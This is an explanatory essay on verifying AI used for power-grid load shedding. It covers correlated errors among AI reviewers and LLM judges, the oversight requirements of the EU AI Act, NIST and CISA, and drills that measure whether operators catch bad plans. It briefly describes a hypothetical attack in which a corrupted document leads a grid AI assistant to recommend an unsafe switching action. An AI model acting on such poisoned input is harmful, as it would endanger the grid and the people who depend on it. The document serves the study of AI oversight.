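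Test results also go out of date, and drift monitors are meant to catch this. The utility stores a statistical summary of the inputs during testing, such as demand, temperature and the number of feeders already out, and software raises an alarm when current inputs differ from it by more than a set amount. An anomaly monitor checks single readings or plans in a similar way, and might flag a plan that puts the whole outage in one district when no earlier plan did. A pass shows that current conditions resemble those during testing, which is a reason to think the test results still apply, provided that the monitor measures whatever has changed.

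Such a monitor would miss the stale register. The clinic opened and the neighbourhood changed, but the register stayed as it was during testing, so the monitor would detect no drift. An alarm that sounds when the register has not changed for six months would work better, but someone would have to anticipate the problem to add it.

### Two layers and one register

In second-model review, one AI model assesses the output of another. The second model can flag problems that no written rule covers, such as a plan that leaves a district without an open pharmacy. A pass establishes only that the second model, with the information it had, flagged no problem. To judge how reliable a pass is, the utility needs to know how often the second model misses an error when the first has made one.

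In the invented case, suppose that the AI wrongly picks a feeder that deserves protection once in 1,000 selections, and that the checker misses 5% of errors. If the two systems fail independently, the calculation is short:

1/1,000 × 5% = 1/20,000

Now suppose that half of the AI's errors come from omissions in the register, which the checker also reads. The checker misses all of those and 5% of the others:

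50% + (50% × 5%) = 52.5%

1/1,000 × 52.5% ≈ 1/1,900

The checker works as well as before, but about ten times as many errors get past it. The rate of undetected errors is p × [s + (1 − s) × m], where p is the AI's error rate, s is the share of its errors that come from a source both systems rely on, and m is the share of the remaining errors that the checker misses. The utility can use this formula to compare ways of spending its money. The figures are again invented.

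| Arrangement | Share of AI errors missed | Wrong selections that remain | Shortages per wrong selection, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 25 |
| Checker fails independently | 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 500 |
| Half the errors come from the shared register | 52.5% | about 1 in 1,900 | 48 |
| Shared register, but the checker catches every other error | 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 50 |
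| Shared register, plus a health authority's list that exposes 80% of its omissions | 12.5% | 1 in 8,000 | 200 |

A perfect checker would barely help, because it would still miss errors that come from the register. Giving the existing checker a second source of facts would leave a quarter as many errors as the perfect checker would. Correcting the register would be better still. If the register had no errors, the AI would make one wrong selection in 2,000, and the existing checker would reduce that to one in 40,000.

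Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats both a system and its check or backup. British air traffic control had one on 28 August 2023, when its flight-planning software received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Partly because a three-letter waypoint code was ambiguous, the software calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it, and stopped. According to BTW Media, the backup was in a separate place with its own power and data feeds, but it ran the same software, received the same message and failed in the same way within about 20 seconds. Staff had to process plans by hand, which cut capacity from 800 an hour to about 60. The Stack, reporting the findings of an independent inquiry, said more than 700,000 passengers had flights delayed or cancelled. Controllers kept the aircraft safe throughout, so the manual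 fallback worked despite the disruption.

The flaw in multiplying failure rates is easy to miss because each rate takes so little testing to support. About 3,000 error-free selections would support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for the AI. If the utility planted about 60 errors and the checker caught them all, that would support a miss rate below 5%. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 20,000, a rate that would take about 60,000 selections to support directly. But the multiplication assumes that the AI and the checker fail independently, and the planted errors hardly test that assumption, because whoever plants them will probably choose sites from the register. Butler and Finelli objected to the same shortcut, arguing that at very high levels of reliability no experiment could justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

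### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

If three pumps wear out at different times, two will normally be working when one breaks. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning doesn't carry over directly to software, whose faults lie in the design. A copy of a program has all the faults of the original. N-version programming, which dates from 1978, tried to get round this by having separate teams write programs from one specification and letting the programs vote, in the hope that the versions would fail separately, as hardware does.

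Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had students at two American universities write 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, using the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clean up. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran every program on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

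Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But their failures coincided more often than chance would explain. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests if the failures had been independent. They did so on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

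The shared faults weren't confined to one university, and Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification had caused them. They attributed two of the shared faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, and thought it possible, though unproven, that some parts of any problem are harder than others. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

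Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, that students wrote them, and that the experiment covered only one application. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some of its supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of describing it inaccurately. The narrower claim that independence needs evidence seems hard to dispute, since the theory's prediction was off by a factor of ten.

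Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification. Whether the versions will fail independently depends partly on how similar the models are.

### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On HELM, a public ranking that covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so two models guessing among them would have agreed a third of the time. On a second ranking, with 349 models and more options per question, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

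Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This makes it harder to get an independent check by buying the two best models on the market.

The paper also shows how shared errors distort a review. If a judging model would itself answer a question wrongly, it marks the same wrong answer as correct when another model gives it, and marks down a better model that answers correctly. Kim and colleagues found that judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company or model family, and underrated more accurate ones.

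Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this favouritism directly. They needed a measure of similarity that didn't simply reward accuracy, because two good models agree a lot just by being right. For instance, two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, an overlap of 82% by chance. Their measure, CAPA, takes the agreement actually observed, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that could remain:

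similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model is.

They then had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that were more like themselves. This held after they allowed for the accuracy of the model being judged, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65, where 0 means no relationship. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked its relative Qwen2.5-7B correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

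A utility might try to dilute these problems with a whole panel of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, assembled nine models from seven families and asked them whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. He then converted the panel into an equivalent number of independent judges, using a standard formula from survey statistics:

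effective judges = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. For this panel r was 0.391:

9 ÷ [1 + (8 × 0.391)] ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ r, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best single member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent votes would justify near-certainty. Some of these errors may be disagreements over the right label, since the people who labelled the sentences often disagreed too. But Kohli got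 similar results on three other sets of items, one of which involved choosing the better of two answers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the same formula to newer models choosing between pairs of answers.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
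| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models came from three different companies and were each 91–93% accurate, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Buying from different companies made almost no difference, since errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

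A count of effective judges measures how much independent information a panel has, but it doesn't predict how often the panel's majority will be right, so it doesn't on its own justify pairing a strong AI with a weaker but different checker. On one set of 400 pairs, the mixed panel of eleven reached the right verdict 91.5% of the time and the three leading models 93.3%. On 300 pairs about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%. Both gaps are small for samples of that size. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples before relying on a panel, and doing so probably matters more than the choice of models.

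None of these experiments involved a power grid, so a utility should not use the 7.7 in its risk assessment. But the experiments do undermine the assumption that a different brand of model is an independent check. The invented utility's trusted examples could be a few hundred feeders whose customers somebody had visited or telephoned. Running the AI and the checker on those would show how often both were wrong together. Even two entirely dissimilar models will make the same mistake if the utility gives both the same faulty register, and this test would expose that problem, while the model studies could not.

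### What NIST's concept note asks for

In the United States, the most relevant official project is NIST's profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, announced in April 2026. So far it consists of a two-page concept note, Sheh and Stanley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026). The profile is meant to direct infrastructure owners to particular risk management practices and help them tell developers and suppliers what they require. It will apply NIST's existing AI risk management framework to the needs of infrastructure, which Sheh and Stanley say include deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output), explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. They also want rigorous testing, and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs at every stage of a system's life.

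The note gives eight examples of AI systems with features that could make them more trustworthy, and these features include most of the checks described above. Agents that respond to cyberattacks have tested guardrails, which are a kind of limit check. Robots and vehicles have simple fail-safe controllers. Systems that predict stability have verifiable performance guarantees, and plant-monitoring systems have monitors that detect conditions outside the range in which engineers verified the systems. None of the examples includes second-model review. The closest is AI that monitors compliance and risk, and Sheh and Stanley keep a human in the loop in that case.

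This concept note sets no thresholds, though it would be unfair to expect them from a concept note. A utility couldn't use it to decide whether 1 in 1,900 is good enough, or how many clean selections to require from a supplier. Sheh and Stanley mention redundant safety systems but don't discuss how to show that the redundant parts won't fail together. This looks like one of the gaps in existing guidance that they ask for comments on.

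NIST does not seem to have published a draft of the profile since the concept note. Its *Concept Note* page invites people from every infrastructure sector to join a "community of interest", through which NIST will collect comments. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page directs readers to the concept note and says NIST is also revising the underlying framework. Developers and utilities may therefore have to wait some time for settled advice.

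### The case for AI auditing AI

Alan Shark, who teaches public policy at George Mason University, argues in *AI auditing AI* for automated checking because AI systems have become too complex, too fast and too deeply embedded in organisations for people to review by hand. An AI auditor can examine millions of outputs without tiring, flag problems as they occur and test difficult cases that no human tester would have time to invent.

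In the invented case, an operator with three minutes to review a plan can't study each of the 40 feeders. Software could check them all against the register, the billing records and a health authority's list almost instantly, and do so for every plan, including those that looked routine. It could also track outages across evenings and flag feeders that lost power every time.

The need for automated checks will probably grow as fewer people work in control rooms. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expect AI to gradually replace human labour in infrastructure, leaving fewer chances for people to step in while something is going wrong.

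Shark's claim that AI auditors don't overlook details is too strong, since Kohli's nine judges all missed the same 51 items. Even a tireless checker with a blind spot will miss the same kind of problem in every decision it covers. Shark does list shared blind spots among the risks, along with cost and the temptation to trust anything an AI has certified.

Defenders of automated checking can fairly reply that the operator has blind spots too, and that she reads the same register. A checker with a second source of facts would almost certainly be better at finding the clinic than a person with three minutes and one source. If the final say depended only on who was most likely to notice an error, software would get it quite often.

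But every check tests a decision against a specification that somebody chose. "Spare everyone who would be in danger without power" would protect a patient on a ventilator at home, while "spare every site on the register" would not, because the patient isn't a site. Similarly, a rule to disconnect as few customers as possible sends every outage to the few feeders that serve a factory and hardly anyone else, while a rule that every feeder must take its turn spreads the outages across the city. The same plan can pass one check and fail the other. More testing would establish precisely which rule the plan follows, but not which rule the city should have.

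A language model used as a reviewer can flag problems in the specification itself. For example, it might flag a register of protected sites as incomplete because it lists no dialysis clinics. That would be very useful, but someone at the utility would still have to decide whether to act on the warning, and the standard behind it would come from the model's training or instructions, which the public had no part in choosing. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel want validation to cover norms as well as function and accuracy, but this raises the same difficulty because someone has to supply the norms.

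Adding another layer of automated checking doesn't help, because if one AI audits another, something has to audit the auditor. Shark calls this the infinite regress problem. He considers using a third AI to check the second, but concludes that human judgement must remain the final arbiter. The regress stops only when an authorised person or body accepts a specification and takes responsibility for it.

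A check also can't take responsibility. When the clinic complains, the utility can produce a full set of passes showing that the plan stayed within its limits, the filter had a proof, the inputs showed no drift and the second model flagged no problem. All of this may be true, and a tribunal should decide how much it counts in the utility's favour. But the clinic wants someone to explain what happened, compensate it and make sure it doesn't happen again, and a passed check does none of these things. Whether an AI could in principle be answerable is a separate dispute, but passing a test wouldn't make it answerable. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel seem to recognise this, because they combine validation with independent auditors and legal liability for failures, including liability without proof of fault.

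A long list of passed checks can make it harder to find out who was responsible. The team that wrote the filter, the team that ran the drift monitor and the company that sold the second model can each show that their part worked, but none of them had the job of calling the clinics.

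## Giving operators real power to refuse or stop

In the invented case, the operator had the right to stop the AI's selection before the breakers opened, but she let it proceed. A utility can easily grant that right, but to use it operators need clear screens, training, a prepared alternative and a manager who tolerates refusals. A utility that provides all of these still needs to check whether its operators catch mistakes.

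### Conditions for a usable override

A group of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- She has causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores her objections.
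- She has epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough to recognise the risk and to choose an action that reduces it.
- She has self-control, so she can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- She has fitting intentions. She wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests.

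On their account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much a given job needs.

The invented operator probably met three of the conditions, but she lacked knowledge, because her only source on protected sites was the register that had misled the AI. She could easily have caught a different error, such as a plan that shed 90 MW instead of 100. A utility therefore has to ask which errors its operators can notice, because asking whether its oversight is effective in general isn't useful.

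The conditions are abstract, so the table below turns them into things that a utility could inspect. The examples are invented.

| What the operator needs | Sign that she lacks it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timely information | The plan reaches her as 40 feeder codes | Show a map with the total load, protected sites and recent outages |
| Understanding | She can't name a situation in which the AI tends to fail | Train her on plans that it got wrong |
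| Technical means | If she rejects the plan, she has no other | Keep an approved rotation list loaded |
| Authority | She must ring a manager before refusing | Put in writing that her refusal stands during the emergency |
| Time | The plan arrives with a minute to spare | Fix the latest time for a refusal and work backwards from it |
| No penalty for a reasonable refusal | Only refusals require a written report | Require the same short note for approvals |

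The last row reflects a warning by Sterz and colleagues that accountability can strengthen or weaken oversight. An operator who expects to explain her decisions may pay closer attention. But if she must file a report whenever she overrides the system, and doubts that she can justify her hunch, she may let a bad output through.

The technical means of refusing matter more in a power shortage than in most settings, because the utility must still shed 100 MW if the operator refuses the AI's plan. She can hardly refuse unless another plan is ready.

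*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool already in use that gives operators in a transmission company's control room several plans for relieving network congestion and leaves the decision entirely to them. It is among the first AI decision-support tools used in such a control room.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has collected examples of oversight that existed only on paper. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve assumptions that organisations tend to make, and gives reasons to doubt each:

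| Subject | What organisations wrongly assume |
|---|---|
| The technology | It will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and it will hand over control in unusual cases |
| People working with it | Automation doesn't influence their judgement; a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it; they have the authority to decide; people and machines do better together; they have the means to override; explanations improve oversight; oversight makes up for a poor system |
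| The people themselves | They know what to do, they are able to do it, and their intentions fit the role |

Poland's public employment service shows how operators can lose their authority in practice. From 2014 to 2019, it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to override the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

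Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to review automated debt notices to welfare recipients and could in theory stop them. But performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees passed them on without a proper review. A utility could create a similar problem by giving its operators a bonus for shedding load quickly.

The assumption about handing over control fits the invented case closely. A system hands over control only if its developers gave it a way to detect when it can't handle a situation. The feeder AI's register looked complete, and the AI had no way to detect that it wasn't, so it would have reported no difficulty.

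EDPS took most of its examples from welfare, medicine and policing, and it expressly avoids interpreting the law. The list is still useful to infrastructure owners because the failures came from targets, workloads and managers, which control rooms also have. None of the failures depended on a particular kind of software.

People may also notice when they have no meaningful choice. In a drone-oversight experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash, than participants with a meaningful choice. The finding concerns how responsible people felt, so it doesn't show that a meaningful choice would have helped them prevent crashes.

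### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act will make some of these conditions compulsory for high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 for those used in infrastructure. It divides the duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, such as a utility that uses it. As explained earlier, it is uncertain whether the hypothetical AI would count as high-risk.

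Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the provider must identify measures that achieve this. In the wording that the European Parliament approved in March 2024, which Sterz and colleagues analyse, those measures must enable the people in charge of oversight to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

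- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information shows it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Deployers have a separate duty under Article 26(2) to give the people in charge of oversight the competence, training, authority and support they need. A utility that bought a system with a working stop button but told its staff never to press it would presumably breach this duty.

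The Act requires oversight to be effective but doesn't define the word. The five abilities apply only as appropriate, so a provider and a regulator can disagree about which of them a given system needs. Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail. A company that follows them will be presumed to comply, but Sterz and colleagues expect courts to decide in the end whether a particular arrangement was effective. They also find the list of abilities uneven, since it names a stop button but describes understanding of the system only vaguely.

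Article 14 has two gaps that would matter to the clinic. First, as Sterz and colleagues point out, it covers understanding the system's output but doesn't mention its input. The operator could have interpreted the list of 40 feeders correctly and still not known that the register behind it was out of date. Second, stopping the feeder AI doesn't make the grid safe, so the utility would have to define the safe state as a working fallback, and the five abilities don't specify how quickly that fallback must take effect.

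The Act also barely addresses motives. Fines may lead companies to comply, but the five abilities don't include protection for an operator who refuses a plan in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

### What Principle 4 adds

The December 2025 guidance by CISA and its partners is voluntary, but it deals specifically with control systems and is more practical than the Act. Under its fourth principle, on oversight and failsafe practices, infrastructure owners should list every AI component and everything that relies on it, and log the inputs and outputs. They should also define a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff can tell when to restore a system from backup.

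How people take part depends on what the AI does. If it only recommends actions, its recommendations can go through the owner's existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies urge caution when the AI controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. They suggest adding points where a person must step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the state of the plant.

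In the guidance, the agencies advise owners to plan how to bypass or replace the AI if it fails, and to add its new ways of failing to their existing safety and incident procedures. They also advise owners to make sure that AI-enabled processes can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and to set performance thresholds below which they do so.

Principle 4 would have helped with the missing fallback, but it gives no figures for how fast the return to manual control should be or how many errors operators should catch. It also doesn't address what happens to an operator who refuses. The agencies recommend exploring tools that explain an AI's decisions, but say it is an open question whether these tools are good enough for operational technology.

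### How well people supervise machines

Doubts about human supervision are older than modern AI. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which the EDPS quotes at length, observed that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge considered this an impossible task, because the operator can't follow the system's calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

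In classic experiments in the late 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues had students, and in other studies airline pilots, perform simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was usually right. Participants made errors of omission, missing events that the aid failed to flag, and errors of commission, following its advice when their other instruments contradicted it.

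Later research suggests that reliable systems make this worse. When a machine is nearly always right, it is rational for the person checking it to attend to something else. Sterz and colleagues cite work by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey on the "learned carelessness" that follows when nothing goes wrong for a while. Improving an AI therefore tends to make the person checking it less attentive, unless the owner acts to prevent it.

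Ben Green's 2022 review applied these doubts to policy. According to Sterz and colleagues, he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they limited fully automated decisions and stressed the need for human discretion. He argued that there was little evidence that people could do what such policies expected. He wanted institutions to take on more of the oversight and to obtain evidence that people can oversee a system before requiring them to.

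Experiments in control rooms are scarce. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes one in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The 47 participants handled a series of faults, some with an AI system that diagnosed the problem and recommended a procedure, and some without it. Using questionnaires, eye tracking, smartwatches and the simulator's logs, the researchers found that the support reduced perceived workload and improved situational awareness in the scenarios tested. The paper also describes an earlier experiment on nuclear plant procedures, in which decision support cut both errors and decision time by 25% among 32 graduate students.

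Both experiments compared people who had support with people who didn't, so they are evidence that good advice helps operators, but not that operators notice bad advice.

Most of the evidence on bad advice comes from other settings:

| Study | Design | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology, 2023, reported by EDPS | 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them wrong | Accuracy fell significantly when the AI was wrong, whatever the radiologist's experience |
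| Antidepressant choice, 2021, reported by EDPS | 220 clinicians judged written cases, some with AI recommendations and explanations | Wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate |
| Hiring and lending, 2025, reported by EDPS | 1,400 professionals; some saw advice from a system designed to reduce bias or from one that wasn't | They were no more inclined to follow the fair system, and tended to put the company's interests first |

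The hiring and lending experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is the most troubling of these for a utility. The professionals served their employer's goals even when nobody had stated them. An operator who believes her company wants the AI to succeed may approve its plans without anyone telling her to.

Explaining the AI's reasoning doesn't reliably help. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which people predicted incomes and reoffending with help from an AI model, and some also received a language model's analysis. The analysis made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how much they relied on the AI, whether they saw it in stages or all at once. EDPS cites research from 2023 in which simple explanations reduced overreliance on AI in difficult tasks, and research from 2021 in which explanations increased overreliance. Different tasks or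 incentives may explain the conflicting results. A utility shouldn't assume that showing operators the AI's reasons will make them more critical of it.

### Lost skill, false alarms and control in name only

Operators who rarely run equipment by hand get worse at it. CISA and its partners warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may overlook safety information that the AI misses. When automated systems failed on Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, the pilots couldn't respond effectively, partly because, according to EDPS, they understood those systems poorly and had come to rely on them.

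One of the agencies' remedies is to keep a person in the loop so that she gets regular practice. But approving plans doesn't give an operator practice at making them, and one who has approved fifty of the AI's feeder plans may never have drawn up her own. The agencies also suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses.

Alarms create a different problem. False ones distract operators and add to the mental effort of an already difficult job. CISA and its partners therefore advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, and some invented figures show why. Suppose, as before, that the AI wrongly picks a feeder once in 1,000 selections. A warning system flags 95% of wrong selections and only 2% of correct ones. Over 25 shortages, the AI makes 1,000 selections:

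Real warnings: 1 × 95% ≈ 1

False warnings: 999 × 2% ≈ 20

The operator sees about 21 warnings, 20 of them false, even though the vendor could honestly describe the system as 95% sensitive. She will probably learn to dismiss the warnings. To make half of them real, the vendor would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

These problems contribute to a gap between the control people have on paper and the control they can exercise in an emergency. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on frontier AI (large general-purpose models and agents) in critical infrastructure. It attributes the gap to automation bias, to systems that pursue the wrong objective or behave differently outside their training conditions, and to what it calls the speed-oversight gap, in which a system acts faster than people can monitor and approve its actions.

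They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical grid operator who uses an AI assistant for advice. An attacker corrupts a document that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks consistent with procedure. The operator has full authority to refuse, but she is short of time and tired of alerts, and nothing on her screen gives her a reason to object, so she accepts the recommendation.

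The survey drew on 226 sources, 40 of which concerned control. Thapa and colleagues state that these counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often control fails. The gap is plausible and has clear precedents in older automation, but nobody seems to have measured it across real infrastructure.

### A drill that measures the override

A utility can at least measure the gap in its own control room. Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, records whether the screener reacts, and gives immediate feedback. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends it to keep people alert when real threats are rare.

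A drill for the invented utility could run as follows:

1. Someone outside the control room prepares 100 feeder plans and plants a known error in 20 of them. Some errors are obvious, such as a wrong total. Others show up only if the operator consults a second source, such as a health authority's list of clinics.
2. Operators review the plans over several shifts, in random order and under the real time limit. Nobody tells them how many are wrong.
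3. The utility counts the planted errors that they catch and the sound plans that they refuse.
4. It switches off the AI and has the operators choose and disconnect 100 MW of load by hand, in a simulator.
5. It introduces a fault and times the return to a safe state.

The drill needs sound plans as well as flawed ones because an operator who refused every plan would catch every error. *From Text to Trust* measures overreliance as the share of wrong AI decisions that a person accepts, and underreliance as the share of correct ones that the person rejects.

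Suppose that the operators catch 18 of the 20 planted errors and refuse 4 of the 80 sound plans.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 18 of 20, or 90% | about 68% to 99% |
| Sound plans refused | 4 of 80, or 5% | about 1% to 12% |

The interval shows how much luck could have affected the result. If the operators' true catch rate were only 68%, they would still catch 18 or more out of 20 about one time in forty. If it were 99%, they would catch 18 or fewer about as rarely. The utility can't rule out any rate between the two, so it shouldn't report 90% to its regulator as a settled figure. Catching 180 out of 200 would give the same 90% with a much narrower interval, from about 85% to 94%.

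The two misses deserve more attention than the average. If the drill included two unregistered clinics and the operators missed both, they caught every other error but failed to catch the kind that did the harm.

The drill results probably also overstate how well operators catch wrong plans. One plan in five was wrong in the drills, so operators had good reason to stay suspicious, but by the earlier figures only about one real plan in 25 contains a wrong selection. Scattering a few test plans through routine training, as airports do with X-ray images, would give a more realistic figure, though it would take longer. Nobody should insert test plans during an actual shortage, because they would use up minutes the operator needs.

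The same figures show why a utility shouldn't punish refusals that prove unnecessary. Suppose the operators perform as well on real plans as in the drill. Over 100 shortages, 4 plans contain an error and 96 don't:

Correct refusals: 4 × 90% = 3.6

Mistaken refusals: 96 × 5% = 4.8

More than half of the refusals would be mistaken, even though the operators are good at their job. A manager who judged each refusal by its outcome would reprimand operators more often than thank them, and they would soon stop refusing. It would be fairer to judge a refusal by what the operator knew at the time. A mistaken refusal causes a delay of a few minutes if a fallback is ready, while a missed error may leave a patient without dialysis.

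For the last step, Thapa and colleagues propose measuring the whole interval from the start of the unsafe behaviour to its effective containment, including the time that people spend interpreting an alert, getting approval and confirming that the danger is over. A vendor's figure for how fast its software detects a fault covers only the beginning. In the invented drill, the times might be these:

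| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| The operator notices that the plan is wrong | 2 minutes |
| She confirms it by telephone | 1 minute |
| She rejects the plan and calls up the approved rotation list | 1 minute |
| The breakers open and she confirms that load has fallen by 100 MW | 4 minutes |
| Total | 8 minutes |

She finishes with two minutes to spare. If the utility also required a manager's approval and that took three minutes, she would need 11 minutes and miss the deadline. The override therefore works in this case because she has the authority to refuse without asking. Calling up the list and switching take five minutes together, so she must decide whether to refuse within the first five minutes.

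If the operators take 14 minutes to choose and disconnect 40 feeders by hand, the utility can't count on manual control as its safe fallback in a ten-minute emergency. It could have them practise until they are faster, or rely on the prepared list and keep it up to date.

### Are people simply poor checkers?

Critics can fairly say that this puts a lot of effort into the wrong component. The experiments with radiologists and with hiring and lending staff largely support Santoro's earlier argument against late intervention. According to EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time. The system may have been right in most of those cases, so the figure alone doesn't prove that the officers were careless, but an override that people hardly ever use gives little reassurance.

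One reply to doubts about human oversight is that it can be designed and measured. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which people caught a machine's mistakes, and research suggesting several ways to help them do so. People can get better at spotting errors if their training exposes them to system failures, or if they are asked to reach their own answer before seeing the machine's. For some classification tasks, people and machines together did better when the machine offered a short list of likely answers instead of one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops with participants to recommend oversight roles with stimulating tasks, autonomy and a chance to build mastery, although workshops like these can't show that the recommendations work.

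The evidence favors the critics' basic point that an untrained, unsupported person is an unreliable check. The evidence that design can fix this is mixed. Sterz and colleagues accept that training and displaying confidence scores have had inconsistent benefits, and most of the studies were done outside control rooms. Operators would also find it hard to form an independent view first in a ten-minute emergency. The claim that a utility can measure oversight is stronger, because a drill requires no theory about what makes people attentive. If operators catch 90% of planted errors, the utility has a reason to rely on them for errors of that kind, but at 30% it knows that their power to override the AI gives little protection.

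The disagreement also depends on what people want from the operator. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three increasingly demanding aims. In a handover, a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, she notices when an output is wrong. In synergy, she intervenes on bad outputs and leaves good ones alone consistently enough that she and the AI together outperform either alone. Most of the discouraging experiments concern the second and third aims. A utility could reasonably expect a well-rehearsed operator to manage a handover, particularly one triggered by an obvious failure, while expecting her to be much less reliable at catching subtle errors.

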